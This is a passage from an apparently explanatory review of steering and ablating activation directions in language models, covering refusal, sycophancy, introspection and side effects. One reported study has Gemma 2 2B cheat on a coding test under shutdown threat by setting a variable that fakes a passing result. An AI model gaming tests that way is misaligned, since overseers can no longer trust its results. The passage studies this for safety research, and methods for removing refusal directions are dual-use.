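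Steering in opposite directions can also produce the same genuine effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether models can report that researchers have added a concept's direction to their activations. It steered along the difference between two concepts and then the opposite way. Both directions triggered a report in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model could detect individually, compared with 3.2% of pairs that it could not. General disruption would probably have affected both groups similarly, so the model's response seems to be non-linear. A failed opposite-sign test is therefore strong evidence of disruption only if output quality also falls.

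### Removing a direction

Two forum reports from 2026 describe directions that predict a behaviour, but removing those directions does not reduce it. Both reports are by independent researchers and deserve less weight than a well-checked paper. The forum automatically rejected the second report under a rule against text written with language models.

The first report estimated directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It covered four model families and compared the difference in means with a logistic-regression probe. Most directions had detection scores of at least 0.91, and all of them could steer the behaviour. Ablation gave mixed results:

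| Model and behaviour | Ablating the difference in means | Ablating the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

The report attributes the problem to features such as formality or sentence length, which vary a lot within each group and also correlate with the label. To correct for this, the researcher removed the direction of greatest variation within the groups before estimating the difference in means. In Gemma 2, ablating the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points. The cosine similarity between the original and corrected directions was only 0.54 in Gemma 2, compared with at least 0.92 in Llama 3.

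The researcher therefore proposes using the corrected direction whenever this cosine is below 0.80, then testing it by ablation. Of the 22 cases, 17 had a working direction. The procedure found one in all 17 and flagged the other five, but the threshold came from the same data. Although the difference in means usually did better in earlier comparisons, these results are a reason not to assume it is always the better choice for ablation.

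The second report studied cheating in Gemma 2 2B. In the main scenario, the model has failed a coding test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again, but it can cheat by setting a variable that fakes a successful result. The researcher trained probes to predict cheating before the model began its answer. The probes scored 0.80 to 0.90 on new examples from the same 17 experimental conditions, but 0.49 to 0.52 on a condition held out of training. They had apparently learned to recognise the conditions, which differed in how often the model cheated. Tests on new data should therefore include new kinds of situation, not just new examples of familiar ones.

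Another probe, which used activations recorded during the answer, separated cheating from honest answers within a condition. The researcher subtracted this probe's direction at every token and collected 30 to 50 answers per condition. The average change in cheating was zero when one language-model judge scored the answers. With another judge, cheating fell by an average of 9 points, mostly because of a 30-point drop in a single condition. The researcher did not test whether adding the direction would increase cheating.

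Adding a different direction increased cheating, and subtracting it reduced cheating. This direction came from 100 pairs of stories about agents acting with or without authorisation. In one scenario, the model cheated in 65% of answers without an edit, 20% after subtracting the direction and 72% after adding it. Each percentage is based on 100 answers. In seven of ten comparisons, cheating was 14 to 52 points higher after adding the direction than after subtracting it. The model still completed a harmless control task every time.

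The report concludes that adding directions works where suppressing a probe's direction does not. But the two experiments also used different directions and different layers, and either difference could explain the result. The measurements were also noisy. For the same unedited condition, one judge found cheating in 80% of answers and the other in 33%, and the sample for a single condition was too small to rule out an effect of 20 points. There is reasonably good evidence that this probe predicted cheating without providing a reliable way to reduce it, but much weaker evidence about why.

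### Checking that the removal worked

Ablating a direction can leave the concept intact even when the edit works as intended. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a newly trained one can read the second copy. The model's performance collapses if its later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second. The information is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

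Jiang ablated one direction in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Newly trained probes recovered their original accuracy, and on two of the three tasks the networks' performance fell by at most 4.9%. Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. This eliminated 78–98% of above-chance performance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing equally many random dimensions eliminated less than 4%.

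The single-direction results were therefore misleading. Removing more directions is not a clean test of necessity either, because iterative projection can also destroy features that merely accompany the concept, as Kumar and colleagues showed. Removing random dimensions doesn't control for this, because they rarely align with those features. Retraining the probe is still a useful check that takes little compute, since the removal was incomplete if the probe's accuracy recovers.

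A more basic check is to measure whether the targeted component fell. Tagliabue and colleagues tried several ways of ablating the pain direction in 25 models. One method changed the weights so that no layer could write along the direction, which reduced the component to zero throughout the network. Another edited the activations during generation, using a different direction at each layer, and lowered the measured component by only about 40%. If behaviour didn't change after that second edit, it could simply mean that the edit had failed.

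The researchers tested the edited models on 100 conversations in which the user insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model. Behaviour stayed essentially the same in 24 of the 25 models, even with the edits that passed the check. But the unedited models had mostly agreed with the user or said that an AI has no feelings, so there was no distress in their answers for ablation to remove. The result therefore does not show that the models lack a representation of pain, which could also survive along other directions, as in Jiang's example. A null result is informative only if the edit reduced the targeted component, a new probe cannot recover the concept, and the unedited model shows the behaviour often enough for a reduction to be visible.

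### Effects on other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects across 17 datasets in seven areas, including bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behaviour. They used five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to make the models answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. Their measure of entanglement covers every dataset outside the area they steered:

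entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or needlessly prolonging a conversation, were among the most affected, degrading by up to 76%. The highest average entanglement for any area exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2%. Some side effects differed in direction between models. For example, steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning.

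The measure counts improvements and losses alike, and it can understate a serious problem. If one of 15 datasets changes by 40 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is only about 10. A high value shows that an edit is unspecific, but this could be because the direction is wrong or because the concepts really overlap.

Siu and colleagues could reduce the side effects. By default, they rejected directions that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a condition was met lowered entanglement again for harmfulness while keeping the full steering effect, but it worked poorly for bias.

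Later results on reasoning are less reassuring. In *HARC*, the same kind of conditional steering made Llama 3.1 8B much less accurate on maths problems, perhaps because they require a worked answer, while the reasoning tests in *SteeringSafety* are multiple-choice. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity, which exposes another gap, since safety can fall on adversarially framed requests even when it holds on plainly harmful ones.

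### A protocol for one harmful concept

Suppose a researcher wants to stop a chatbot from helping with fraud by ablating a fraud direction. A reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Write matched pairs of requests that differ in whether they are fraudulent but share their topic, length and style. One might ask for an email that tricks customers into revealing a password, and the other for an email that warns them not to. Keep only pairs in which the model answers both requests, so that the difference doesn't include refusal.
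2. Estimate the direction from phishing, fake invoices and investment scams. Hold out romance scams and fake charities entirely, and include adversarially framed requests in the final test.
3. Check that the direction detects fraud in the held-out subtypes. Then add and subtract it at a strength that causes only a small, fixed change on neutral text. The two edits should have opposite effects on how fraudulent the answers are, without making them incoherent.
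4. Ablate the direction and restore the harmless average. Measure the component along it at later layers, and train a new probe on the edited activations.
5. Repeat the ablation with 100 random directions along which activations vary about as much. Also ablate a direction for banking, because random directions do not control for topic.
6. Test 200 fraudulent requests and 200 matched harmless ones, all of which the unedited model answers. Use a judge that played no part in choosing the direction. Residual harm is the share of fraudulent requests that the edited model still helps with, and over-removal is the share of harmless requests that it no longer answers well.

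The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Direction ablated | Residual harm | Over-removal |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 25% | 10% |
| Banking | 70% | 45% |
| Median random direction | 97% | 2% |

The fraud direction does much better than either control, so neither the size of the edit nor the topic of banking explains most of its effect. The researcher should then split both scores by subtype. If residual harm is 5% for fake charities and 45% for romance scams, the direction has a coverage error, and the researcher should add romance scams to the training pairs and hold out a different subtype. If the harmless requests that fail are mostly about banking, the pairs may not have matched the topic well enough. If better pairs don't help and a new probe finds no trace of fraud after the edit, entanglement becomes the more likely explanation.
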